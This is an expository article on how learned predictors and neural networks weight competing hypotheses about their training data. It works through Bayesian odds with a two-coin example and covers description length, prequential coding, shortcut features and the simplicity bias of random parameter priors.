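# How learned predictors weight rival hypotheses about their training distribution

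## Hypotheses, evidence and weights: the background

A predictor is anything that assigns probabilities to the next observation, given the observations before it. A formula for tomorrow's chance of rain is a predictor, and so is the language model behind a chatbot, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reduces a predictor to a function that takes any finite string of zeros and ones and returns a probability for each possible next digit. A learned predictor gets its probabilities from training on examples.

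Those examples rarely pin down one account of where they came from. A hypothesis here is a candidate account of the process that generated the data, precise enough to assign the data a probability. Several hypotheses can fit the same data perfectly. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, gives the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The popular explanation is "add 4", which continues with 15 and 19. But computing −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11 from the last number x also produces 3, 7 and 11 exactly, and then continues with −19.9 and 1043.8. No measure of fit on the four known numbers can distinguish the two rules.

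Noisy data make the problem worse, because a flexible enough hypothesis can fit the noise as well. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) notes that for any n points on a graph, some polynomial of degree n−1 passes through all of them but typically misses badly on a second sample from the same source. Similarly, a network that had memorized its training examples and one that had found the law behind them could look identical on those examples. The difference shows only on new data for which their predictions differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a general version of this condition, in which two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if some possible outcome has a different probability under each.

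A model "weights" one hypothesis above another if its predictions are closer to those of the first. We need separate evidence to determine whether anything inside the model represents either hypothesis.

### Two coins

Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin, A, which is fair, and B, which lands heads 80% of the time. Nine in ten of the coins are kind A, so before any toss A has a prior weight of 0.9 and B has 0.1. Someone draws a coin, tosses it ten times and gets eight heads.

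The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that actually turned up. Under A, any particular run of ten tosses has probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. Under B, a run with eight heads and two tails has probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. The likelihood ratio (statisticians also call it the Bayes factor) is therefore about 6.9 in favor of B. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that MacKay uses, combines this with the prior:

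posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds of B against A are 1/9 × 6.9, or about 0.76, which gives B a posterior probability of about 0.43. A is still more probable, even though the data were nearly seven times as probable under B, because the prior odds of B against A were only 1/9.

Updating the odds after each toss gives the same answer. Each head multiplies the odds on B by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The posterior after one toss becomes the prior for the next. Chedid (2026) writes out this scheme for arbitrary sequences in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*.

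The posterior predictive gives the chance of heads on the next toss. It averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each hypothesis by its posterior probability. Here it is 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.8 ≈ 0.63, up from 0.53 before the first toss.

Fit alone would have favored a silly third hypothesis, that the coin follows a fixed script that happens to match the observed sequence exactly. Its likelihood is 1, about 150 times that of B. But there are 1,024 possible scripts for ten tosses, and someone who allowed a 0.1% chance of a scripted coin would have to divide that among them. The matching script therefore starts with a probability of about one in a million, and its perfect fit raises that only to about 0.06%. The same reasoning applies to a memorized list when nothing singled it out beforehand.

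In the puzzle, the bag supplies the prior. Usually no such source exists. Sterkenburg sets out the standard view that there is no universal prior and that every learning method makes restrictive assumptions, which suit some circumstances and fail in others. One long tradition gives more prior weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence and then halts. Nobody writes down a neural network's prior, which results from how engineers build and train the network.

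### The same calculation in bits

Long products of small probabilities are awkward, so most work on learned predictors uses logarithms instead. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. For coin A, the loss is 1 bit on every toss. For coin B, it is 0.32 bits for a head and 2.32 bits for a tail. Over the ten tosses, the total loss is 10 bits for A and 7.22 bits for B.

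These are bits in the ordinary sense of computer storage. Grünwald explains that every probability distribution has a code that uses minus log₂ of an outcome's probability, in bits, to record that outcome, up to rounding. One of his examples resembles coin B with its bias reversed. It is a string of 10,000 digits with about four times as many zeros as ones. A code built for that bias needs about 0.72 bits per digit, so it compresses the string to roughly 7,200 bits. A string of fair tosses can almost never be compressed.

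The equivalence between prediction and compression also holds for large models. Developers train current language models to minimize log loss, so they are in effect training compressors, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) uses compression as a test. It scores a model by the ideal code length of a document under the model's predictions, divided by the document's uncompressed size. The score leaves out the bits needed to store the model, which is harmless when measuring prediction but matters when comparing a simple hypothesis with an elaborate one.

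Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, with the results measured in bits. B's log odds start at −log₂ 9 = −3.17 bits. Each head adds 0.68 bits and each tail subtracts 1.32, so eight heads and two tails add 2.78 bits. This brings B's log odds to −0.39 bits, which matches the earlier odds of 0.76, since 2^−0.39 = 0.76.

How long should B take to catch up, if the coin really is B? On average it gains 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.278 bits a toss. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true distribution p from the wrong one q:

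KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

*Kullback Leibler Distance (KL)* describes KL divergence as the expected extra message length per observation from using a code based on the wrong distribution. It is never negative, and it is not symmetric. If the coin is fair, a code based on B uses an average of 0.322 extra bits per toss, while a code based on a fair coin uses 0.278 extra bits if B is true.

Dividing 3.17 by 0.278 gives 11.4, so on average B overtakes after about 11 or 12 tosses, but single runs vary widely. When the coin really is B, B is ahead in only about 56% of runs after 12 tosses and in about 87% after 30.

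The prior gap is fixed, while the evidence grows with the amount of data. Prior odds a thousand times worse would add only 10 bits to the gap, or about 36 tosses. But the rate at which evidence accumulates depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. If B landed heads 51% of the time instead of 80%, the original 3.17 bits would take about 11,000 tosses to make up. A weak prior preference can therefore last through a great deal of training data when the rivals make nearly the same predictions on it, and it never goes away if their predictions are identical on all of it.

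### Averaging and selecting

After eight heads in ten, someone who has to name a coin should name A. It doesn't follow that they should predict the next toss as if A were certain. MacKay is firm that comparing hypotheses is a different thing from choosing one, and that ideal Bayesian prediction sums over all of them. The two policies give quite different forecasts while the evidence is thin:

| Tosses | Heads | Posterior of B | Chance of heads, averaging | Chance of heads, selecting |
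|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Averaging changes the prediction gradually as evidence accumulates, while selecting one hypothesis makes the prediction jump when the selected hypothesis changes. If the prior was right, averaging also has a lower expected log loss, which on the eleventh toss is 0.95 bits, compared with 1 bit for committing to A and 1.06 bits for committing to B.

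A stronger result needs no assumption about the true source. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that a weighted mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. For B, this limit is 3.32 bits for any number of tosses. After the ten tosses in the example, the mixture's total loss is 9.33 bits, 2.11 more than B's.

The guarantee covers only hypotheses that are in the mixture. Suppose the coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. Both accounts are then wrong, but A is slightly closer (off by 0.066 bits a toss, against 0.088 for the other). With enough tosses, the predictor becomes almost certain that the coin is fair, even though heads keep coming up 65% of the time. A high posterior weight therefore shows only that a hypothesis did better than the others in the mixture.

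A hypothesis with high weight does not necessarily have much influence on the output. In an example of Chedid's, one hypothesis has weight 0.95 and gives a certain outcome probability 0.70, while its rival gives 0.69. The average is 0.6995, and changing the weights would barely change it. A low-weight hypothesis can matter a great deal when the predictions differ more. If the favored hypothesis gives a token probability zero and the other, at weight 0.05, gives it 0.8, the average is 0.04, all of it from the unlikely hypothesis. A predictor that used only the favored hypothesis would give the token probability zero, and its log loss would be infinite if the token appeared. For the same reason, a model's outputs provide information about its weights only on inputs where the hypotheses disagree.

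### Weighting in the parameters and weighting in the context

The coin puzzle has one learner and one run of data, but a neural network receives data at two stages, and weighting can happen at either.

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, in many small steps to reduce its loss on the training examples. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates that list with a weighted mix of information from other tokens in the input, usually only the earlier ones. In-context learning is when a model adapts its predictions to examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the parameters as holding a general procedure acquired in training, and the activations, the temporary values computed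 for one input, as holding information about the task from that input.

If a transformer were trained on many runs of tosses, each with a new coin drawn from the bag, the network with the lowest possible log loss would assign a probability of 0.63 to heads on the next toss after seeing eight heads in ten. The 9-to-1 prior would be stored in its parameters, because it reflects the training runs as a whole. The factor of 6.9 would come from the ten tosses in the context and would no longer apply when the next run began.

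There are also rival hypotheses about the training distribution. The bag might hold two kinds of coin, or it might hold coins of every bias, all equally common. A Bayesian predictor with the second prior behaves as if it had seen one extra head and one extra tail, so after 8 heads in 10 flips it predicts heads with probability (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. Both predictors follow Bayes' rule within the context, but their priors describe different bags of coins. Only training can determine which predictor the network resembles.

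Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, built their theory on these two levels. They trained transformers on sequences from a limited set of tasks. In one case the sequences were draws from urns of colored balls, which is the coin bag with more than two outcomes. Their theory combines a memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training, with a generalizing predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. In their account, training shifts posterior weight between the two predictors, and the network's output on a given context is the weighted average of their predictions.

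A single output doesn't show at which level a network is weighting hypotheses. Suppose the coin-trained network sees eight heads in ten flips and predicts heads with probability 0.70. It might be averaging the two-coin and every-bias predictors, with a weight of about 0.42 on the first, or it might be a pure two-coin predictor that overestimates the share of B coins, putting it at about 0.23. A run of ten straight heads would distinguish the two, because the first network would predict 0.86 and the second 0.79. Experiments in this area therefore need many contexts, including some chosen to be unlike the training data.

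Real tasks can draw on both stages at once. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies sequences that all share one table of transition probabilities, which the network can store in its parameters. The influence of each earlier position varies from sequence to sequence, so the network has to infer it from the context. The balance between the stages can also change during training. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models this balance as a gate that chooses between a predictor that relies on the parameters and one that relies on the context, and derives conditions under which in-context learning first appears and later fades.

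There is direct evidence that a network can generalize differently from the same ambiguous data depending on whether it learns them in training or reads them in context. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used items with two features. They gave small transformers the combinations AX and AW with one label and BW with another, then tested them on BX, which was new. A rule based only on the first feature gives BX the same label as BW. Similarity gives a tie, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. Transformers that learned the three combinations in training followed the rule completely. When the combinations appeared only in the context, the transformers split evenly between the two labels, as expected from similarity, although their earlier training had favored neither approach.

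That contrast varies among transformers. Given a version of the task in words, a language model with 70 billion parameters leaned partly toward the rule in context, while one with 1 billion parameters relied almost entirely on similarity. Chan and colleagues also found that a small transformer followed the rule in context after they trained it on sequences that required rules. A network therefore learns how to treat ambiguous evidence in its context at least partly from its training data.

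## Description length as a measure of weight

The coin puzzle measured evidence in bits but took its prior from the contents of a bag. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures the prior in bits as well. The score of a hypothesis H on data D is the sum of two lengths:

description length = L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis, which is the hypothesis's total log loss on the data. The preferred hypothesis has the smallest sum of the two. Adding detail to a hypothesis usually increases L(H) and reduces L(D|H), so it is worthwhile only if the reduction is larger than the increase. Grünwald calls this two-part code the "crude" version of MDL, to distinguish it from Rissanen's later refinements.

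### Code lengths as prior weights

Anyone decoding such a message has to know where the hypothesis ends and the data begin, so no hypothesis's codeword may be the start of another's. By the Kraft inequality, the values of 2^−L(H) for any code of this kind add up to at most 1 over all hypotheses, so they can serve as prior probabilities. A hypothesis that takes L(H) bits to state has a prior weight of 2^−L(H), and a prior weight of w corresponds to a code length of −log₂ w, up to rounding. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that at most 2^k hypotheses can therefore have descriptions of k bits or fewer.

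In the coin puzzle, the prior weights of the fair coin A and the biased coin B come to 0.15 and 3.32 bits. Adding the log losses for eight heads in ten tosses gives description lengths of 10.15 bits for A and 10.54 for B. B's deficit of 0.39 bits is the same as under Bayes' rule. The script that matched all ten tosses has no log loss, but stating it takes about 20 bits. When used to choose a single hypothesis, description length and Bayes' rule both select the one with the highest posterior probability, as *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) notes.

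Weighting hypotheses by description length leaves the problem of choosing a prior unsolved, because someone still has to choose the code for hypotheses. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another. The universal prior uses a general-purpose programming language as the code. Rissanen's refined MDL instead measures how many different patterns of data a whole family of hypotheses can fit.

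Models with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility, and refined MDL accounts for this difference. Grünwald describes an experiment on two laws relating light intensity to perceived brightness, Fechner's and Stevens', which have two free parameters each. The experimenters simulated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the trials, even though Fechner's had generated the data. Because Stevens' law is more flexible, refined MDL selects Fechner's when the two fit equally well.

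### Where MDL departs from Bayesian averaging

A two-part code commits to one hypothesis instead of averaging, and it is never shorter than the Bayesian mixture's code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves this from the fact that the mixture's probability for the data is a sum of nonnegative terms, of which the two-part code uses only the largest. For the ten coin tosses, the mixture's code is 9.33 bits long and the best two-part code is 10.15. The gap is minus the logarithm of the chosen hypothesis's posterior probability, so it shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches 1. After 32 heads in 40 tosses, the gap is about 0.006 bits.

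The penalty for committing to a hypothesis can be much larger in prediction. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter bound a predictor's total squared error over an unlimited run of data, assuming that the true source is among the hypotheses and has prior weight w. The bound is ln(1/w) for the Bayesian mixture and 1/w + ln(1/w) for a predictor that compares the shortest descriptions of the possible continuations. If the true source takes 20 bits to state, so that w = 2^-20, the bounds are about 14 and about a million.

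In their example of how this can happen, the true source prints ones forever. Each of its 999 rivals prints ones up to a different point and zeros from then on, and all 1,000 hypotheses have equal weight. At each of the first 999 steps, exactly one surviving rival predicts that the next digit is a zero. Its description is as short as the true source's, so a predictor that uses only the shortest description of each continuation gives a zero a 50% chance every time and loses 999 bits in all. The mixture compares that rival's weight with the total weight of all the surviving hypotheses, and loses about 10 bits in all.

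A Bayesian prior usually expresses belief, whereas MDL treats a code as a tool for finding regularities. Rissanen objected to assuming that any hypothesis on the list had generated the data, and using a code this way makes sense even if every hypothesis is false. Grünwald accordingly defends the preference for simple hypotheses as a good strategy for small samples. This strategy doesn't require the world to be simple, and the hypothesis that MDL selects can become more complex as data accumulate.

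### Prequential coding

The two-part code gives absurd results when applied naively to neural networks. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, considered CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Encoding the labels of its 50,000 training images without a model takes 166,000 bits. Writing down a network with a million parameters, at 32 bits each, takes 32 million bits, so by this measure the network is far worse than no model.

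Prequential coding (the word comes from "predictive sequential") never writes the parameters down. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) credits it to Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid, who both published it in 1984. In the usual telling, Alice has a set of images and their labels, Bob has only the images, and Alice wants to send him the labels. They agree beforehand on a network, its initial parameters and a training procedure, including the seed for any random numbers. They then proceed as follows:

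1. Alice sends the first block of labels using a uniform code, at log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits a label.
2. Alice and Bob each train a copy of the network on the labels sent so far. The copies come out identical.
3. Alice encodes the next block with the probabilities that the trained network gives to the labels. Each label costs its log loss, and Bob can decode it because he has the same network.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left.

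Bob ends up with all the labels. He also gets the final network by training once more, though Alice never sent a parameter. The total message length is the prequential code length. Alice encodes every label before the network trains on it, so memorizing past labels doesn't shorten the message unless it helps predict later ones.

In the coin example, the predictor that started with every bias equally likely has a total log loss of 8.95 bits on eight heads and two tails, whatever their order. Using its final estimate of 0.75 for every flip would have given a loss of 7.32 bits. The extra 1.63 bits come from having to learn the bias from the flips.

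Blier and Ollivier found that the same method gave deep networks a reasonable description length. The best prequential code for the CIFAR10 labels took 45,300 bits, 27% of the uniform code, with a network that classified 93% of test images correctly. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, it took 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 for the uniform code. A variational code, which describes the parameters only approximately and whose length training can minimize directly, took 89,000 bits on CIFAR10. A network with many parameters can therefore still give a short description of the labels, provided the code doesn't list the parameters.

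The code penalizes models that predict badly at first. One large network's predictions on CIFAR10 became better than uniform guessing after 1,000 images, but its total code length took 5,000 images to recover from the bad early predictions. Blier and Ollivier reduced this penalty by switching between models as the amount of data grew.

### The cost of a model as an area

Suppose we plot a learner's loss on the next example against the number of examples it has trained on. The curve falls and eventually levels off. The prequential code length is the whole area under the curve. The part below the final level is what the data would cost someone who already had the trained model, and the part above it is the cost of the model:

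L(model) ≈ Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss)

On this measure, a hypothesis is simple if the learner picks it up from few examples. The description length always depends on the learner, and it will be shorter for a network that learned something useful in earlier training.

Blier and Ollivier offered this reading of the area as an interpretation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a proof for some cases in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They use the final loss on the training data and define a code for parameters based on the networks that training tends to produce. On average, the area is at least as large as the trained parameters' description length under that code, so it may overstate that length. The proof needs a condition that fails if the network underfits or if it memorizes so thoroughly that its parameters nearly identify the labels.

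In their experiments, the area had a correlation of 0.92 with overfitting, measured as the gap between training and test loss, across 540 networks trained on CIFAR10. Three of 99 networks trained on a harder dataset had a negative area, which can't be a description length, and all three had underfitted badly.

The amount of code length attributed to the model depends on which final loss is subtracted. If a network has memorized 50,000 random labels in ten classes, its training loss is near zero, so subtracting that loss attributes nearly the whole code length, about 166,000 bits, to the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss on fresh test data instead. For random labels that loss stays at chance, and they show that the expected difference is zero. The area above the test loss therefore excludes memorized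 detail and counts only what carries over to new data.

### The crossover

With a cost for each model, we can work out how much data a complex hypothesis needs to overtake a simple one. Let C be the cost of stating a hypothesis, and let d be its average excess loss per example over the true distribution (the KL divergence from the coin puzzle). Some randomness in the data costs every hypothesis the same, so it drops out of the comparison. After N examples the expected description length, apart from that shared part, is C + Nd. The complex hypothesis has the shorter description when

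C_complex + N d_complex < C_simple + N d_simple

which rearranges, as long as the complex hypothesis predicts better, to

N > (C_complex − C_simple) / (d_simple − d_complex)

Suppose a simple hypothesis takes 50 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.10 bits per example, while a complex one takes 1,050 bits and has a loss of 0.02. Their total description lengths are equal after 1,000/0.08 = 12,500 examples, at 1,300 bits each, and beyond that the complex hypothesis has the shorter total. If its advantage per example were half as large, the totals would be equal after 25,000 examples.

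The same arithmetic explains why memorizing can be the best policy at first. If the labels are noise-free and split evenly between two classes, listing them takes one bit each. The list is shorter than the 50-bit hypothesis for up to 55 examples and longer after that.

The change at the crossover is abrupt, even for a Bayesian who averages the two hypotheses. Each example shifts the log odds by 0.08 bits on average, so the expected log odds move from the equivalent of 10 to 1 for the simple hypothesis to 10 to 1 against it within about 83 examples. That is less than 1% of the data needed to reach the crossover.

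### Colored digits and watermarks

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether real networks switch where this formula predicts. They studied shortcut features, which are easy to use and predictive in the training data but unreliable elsewhere. A standard example is a classifier that tells water birds from land birds by the background instead of the bird, so it does well when the two match but mislabels a duck on a lawn.

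They built images whose features they could control. The task was to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The digit's shape was the robust feature. Each digit was red or green, and each image belonged to one of two environments. Red went with high digits and green with low ones in one environment, and the colors were reversed in the other. Some images had a watermark, a random black-and-white pattern in the rightmost column of pixels. Each environment had its own bank of patterns, so memorizing them made it possible to tell which environment a watermarked image came from.

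One experiment pitted the color shortcut against the digit's shape. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, and there were no watermarks. Color alone therefore gave the right answer 75% of the time, leaving 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while shape fully determined the label. Color is much easier to learn than the shapes of ten digits. According to the formula, a network should rely on color when data are scarce and on shape once it has enough data.

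In the other experiment, the digit's shape was the simpler option. The two environments were equally common, which made color useless by itself, and the experimenters flipped 15% of the labels so that shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Each environment had 50 watermarks. A network that had memorized all 100 could identify the environment, interpret the color accordingly and get every label right, including the flipped ones. This is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which makes the best possible use of every cue in the training distribution. Here the formula implies that a network should rely on shape at first and later stop using it.

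To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues estimated two description lengths for each candidate, one for the model and one for the data given the model. For the model, they shuffled every feature except the one of interest in the training sets, trained networks from scratch on larger and larger samples, and measured the area between the held-out loss curve and its final value. For the data, they used the candidate's loss on held-out images from the original mixture. They also included half-trained versions of each candidate, which have shorter model descriptions but predict less well, since a network might learn only roughly what digits look like. For each N, they predicted the candidate with the shortest total description length.

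Separately, they trained ordinary networks on the full images at each N. To measure which features those networks relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switching point was the N at which shuffling the new feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations and were close in absolute terms. The points also moved as the formula predicts. Networks stopped relying on color sooner when it was noisier. They switched to watermarks sooner when the digits were noisier, and later when the watermark bank was larger.

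This experiment is good evidence for the trade-off between model complexity and fit, though its measure of complexity depended on the networks, because it came from the learning curves of the same kind of network trained on each feature separately. The experiment shows that how fast a network learns each feature alone, together with how well each feature predicts, is enough to forecast which one the network will use when both are present. It doesn't show that a complexity measure computed without networks, such as program length, would have worked as well.

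### The window for the robust feature

Taken together, the two experiments imply a range of dataset sizes in which the robust feature wins. Below the range, the shortcut is cheaper overall. Above it, the use of every cue is. The earlier numbers can illustrate this, with the 50-bit hypothesis as the shortcut, the 1,050-bit one as the robust feature, and a third hypothesis that uses every cue, costs 5,050 bits and has no excess loss. The entries are total bits:

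| Examples | Shortcut | Robust feature | Every cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 1,070 | 5,050 |
| 12,500 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 5,050 |
| 40,000 | 4,050 | 1,850 | 5,050 |
| 200,000 | 20,050 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,050 | 21,050 | 5,050 |

The robust feature gives the shortest description between 12,500 and 200,000 examples. If the third hypothesis, which uses every cue, took only 1,250 bits to state, it would replace the shortcut as the shortest description at 12,000 examples, and the robust feature would never be the shortest.

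Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes protect a model, because complicated and unreliable cues then take more bits to describe than they save. In the watermark experiment, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate training-set sizes and then fell. But their two main demonstrations each covered one end of that range, using different data, and a developer would need to know both ends before deciding to discard data.

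The theory also assumes that the candidates use separate features, whereas most real cues overlap and each predicts a little. It predicts that the learner drops one feature entirely when it adopts the next, but the trained networks shifted gradually. Averaging over the two full candidates would not explain the gradual shift, because their odds change too fast. Marty and colleagues suggest that hybrid solutions exist near the crossover that use part of the complex feature and keep some of the simple one. The evidence is also limited to small networks with two hidden layers trained on simple images, because estimating the description lengths requires training many networks from scratch.

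### Does more data favor the truer hypothesis?

Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proved that if the true distribution is on a countable list of hypotheses, the predictions of the hypothesis that MDL selects converge to the true ones, even if the examples aren't independent. This doesn't show that a learner with a simplicity bias will always get to the truth with enough data, because the theorem requires the truth to be on the list and covers only predictions about more data from the same source.

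The watermark experiment is a counterexample once the data source changes. With more data, the networks shifted from using the digit's shape to using a combination of watermark and color, though only the shape would still have worked in a new environment. In one sense this was a move toward the truth, because the watermarks did identify the environments in the training data. "Truer" can mean closer to the training distribution or closer to the relationship that holds in every environment, and training on more data favors only the first.

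More data can also fail to help because a shortcut fits perfectly. Yang, Li and colleagues consider language models that write out the steps of a computation, where an intermediate value may equal the final answer throughout the training domain. Copying that value is a shorter rule than doing the computation, and more data from that domain provides no evidence against it. Their guarantee for MDL still holds, but only for new cases from the training distribution. If the true rule takes 1,000 bits to state, then with 95% confidence the rule MDL selects after 100,000 examples errs on at most 0.7% of those cases.

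Description length can favor a bad classifier even when the distribution doesn't change. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem with one good classifier, which errs 20% of the time, and an infinite list of bad ones, which err, say, 35% of the time. The bad classifiers are all right on the easy examples. On the hard ones, which make up 70% of the data, each is right or wrong at random, independently of the others. In any sample of N examples, some bad classifier far down the list will have classified every hard example correctly. It typically appears after about 2^(0.7N) classifiers, so identifying it takes about 0.70 bits per example. The good classifier takes few bits to identify, but recording its mistakes takes 0.72 bits per example. The bad classifier therefore gives the shorter description, though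 it is still wrong on 35% of new data.

A larger sample exposes the old lucky classifier, but there is always a new one further down the list, and MDL selects it for the same reason. The crossover formula doesn't apply, because it compares hypotheses whose own description lengths stay fixed while N grows. Averaging doesn't help either, since Grünwald and Langford prove that the standard Bayesian classifier does just as badly. The failure comes from a false assumption shared by every hypothesis on the list, that a classifier's mistakes are equally likely on all inputs. Grünwald and Langford also show that trading fit against complexity using a bound on the error rate, instead of a code length, does converge to the best classifier.

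## Where a network's prior preferences come from

The colored-digit experiments measured how hard each feature was for a network to learn, but they didn't explain why shapes were harder than colors. The network's design and training method must be part of the reason, because they make some functions much more likely to be learned than others.

### Counting functions in parameter space

Many parameter settings can make a network compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a third parameter b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each parameter can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them output 0 for every input, and four output 1 for every input. Eleven other functions, such as "both inputs are 1", have one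 setting each. The remaining three of the 16 possible functions, including "exactly one input is 1", have none.

Drawing the parameters at random therefore gives a constant function 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% when drawing one of the 16 functions at random.

Now suppose the training data show that the output is 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0). Fifteen parameter settings fit these data, and twelve of them always output 0. A random draw from those fifteen settings would give the all-zero function with probability 80%. Four functions fit the data, so drawing from them at random instead would lower that probability to 25%. The 80% figure is a Bayesian posterior whose prior comes only from how parameters map to functions.

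A network's prior probability P(f) for a function f is the probability that randomly drawn parameters make the network compute f. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this prior for networks with ten layers of 40 neurons. Each network took a string of seven binary digits as input and output a single 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so listing a function's outputs in order gives a string of 128 binary digits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions.

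The experimenters drew 100 million sets of parameters from a bell curve centered on zero and recorded the function that each produced. They scored each function's complexity K by its Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from the family of compression methods behind zip files. It is low for strings with many repeated patterns. They found that P(f) falls roughly exponentially as K rises, in line with an upper bound of the form

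P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b don't depend on the function. Because this is only an upper bound, it implies that complex functions are individually rare but not that every simple function is common.

### How strong the bias has to be

A random draw from a prior that favors simple functions can still produce a complex one, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has roughly the same total probability.

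With a slightly weaker bias, complex functions have most of the total probability. If P(f) falls as 2^(−0.9K) instead, the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K). Functions of complexity 100 are then together about 1,000 times as probable as those of complexity zero, although each one is far less probable.

Mingard and colleagues could test the effect of weakening the simplicity bias because their networks used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, to compute each neuron's output. Raising the spread of the random weights in such a network makes its outputs more erratic and weakens the bias. With a spread of 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. With a spread of 8, complex functions accounted for most of it. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were 3 × 10³⁸ functions in total,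 so its probability was only about 3 in 10¹⁴.

The difference also appeared in trained networks. The experimenters trained both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit 64 known outputs, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance on the test. On simple targets, the networks with the stronger bias toward simple functions made far fewer errors than those with the weaker one. They typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the networks with the weaker bias learned functions more complex than the target. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets, since a bias toward simple functions doesn't help there.

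In another test, the experimenters discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the random learner's error, but it made little difference to the strongly biased network because the extra functions had so little prior weight. This answers an old worry about networks with more parameters than data, since the ability to express complicated functions does little harm if the network rarely arrives at them.

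### Does gradient descent sample from this prior?

The standard way to train a network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes small adjustments to the parameters, each based on a random batch of examples. Nobody trains a network by drawing random parameters until a set fits the data, so the prior from random draws is relevant only if SGD arrives at functions with similar probabilities.

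When the labels are noise-free, a function either fits the training set or doesn't, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. The functions that fit keep the same relative probabilities they had in the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples.

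Mingard and colleagues used this to predict the complexity of the functions that SGD would find. They couldn't sum over all functions, so for each level of complexity they averaged the survival probability over the five functions with the fewest errors, then multiplied the result by the measured prior for that level. They compared the prediction with the results of SGD over 1,000 random starting points and training sets. The prediction captured the main trends for three targets, several training set sizes and both weight scales. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

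The experiment shows that a prior measured without any training can predict roughly how complex a trained network's function will be, but not which function it will learn.

An earlier study by Mingard and others, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), estimated how often SGD arrived at individual functions when networks were trained to zero error on standard datasets, and compared this with each function's Bayesian posterior probability. The two correlated closely. A tiny fraction of the functions had most of the posterior probability, and SGD mostly found those functions. The study concluded that SGD is not the primary source of the networks' bias.

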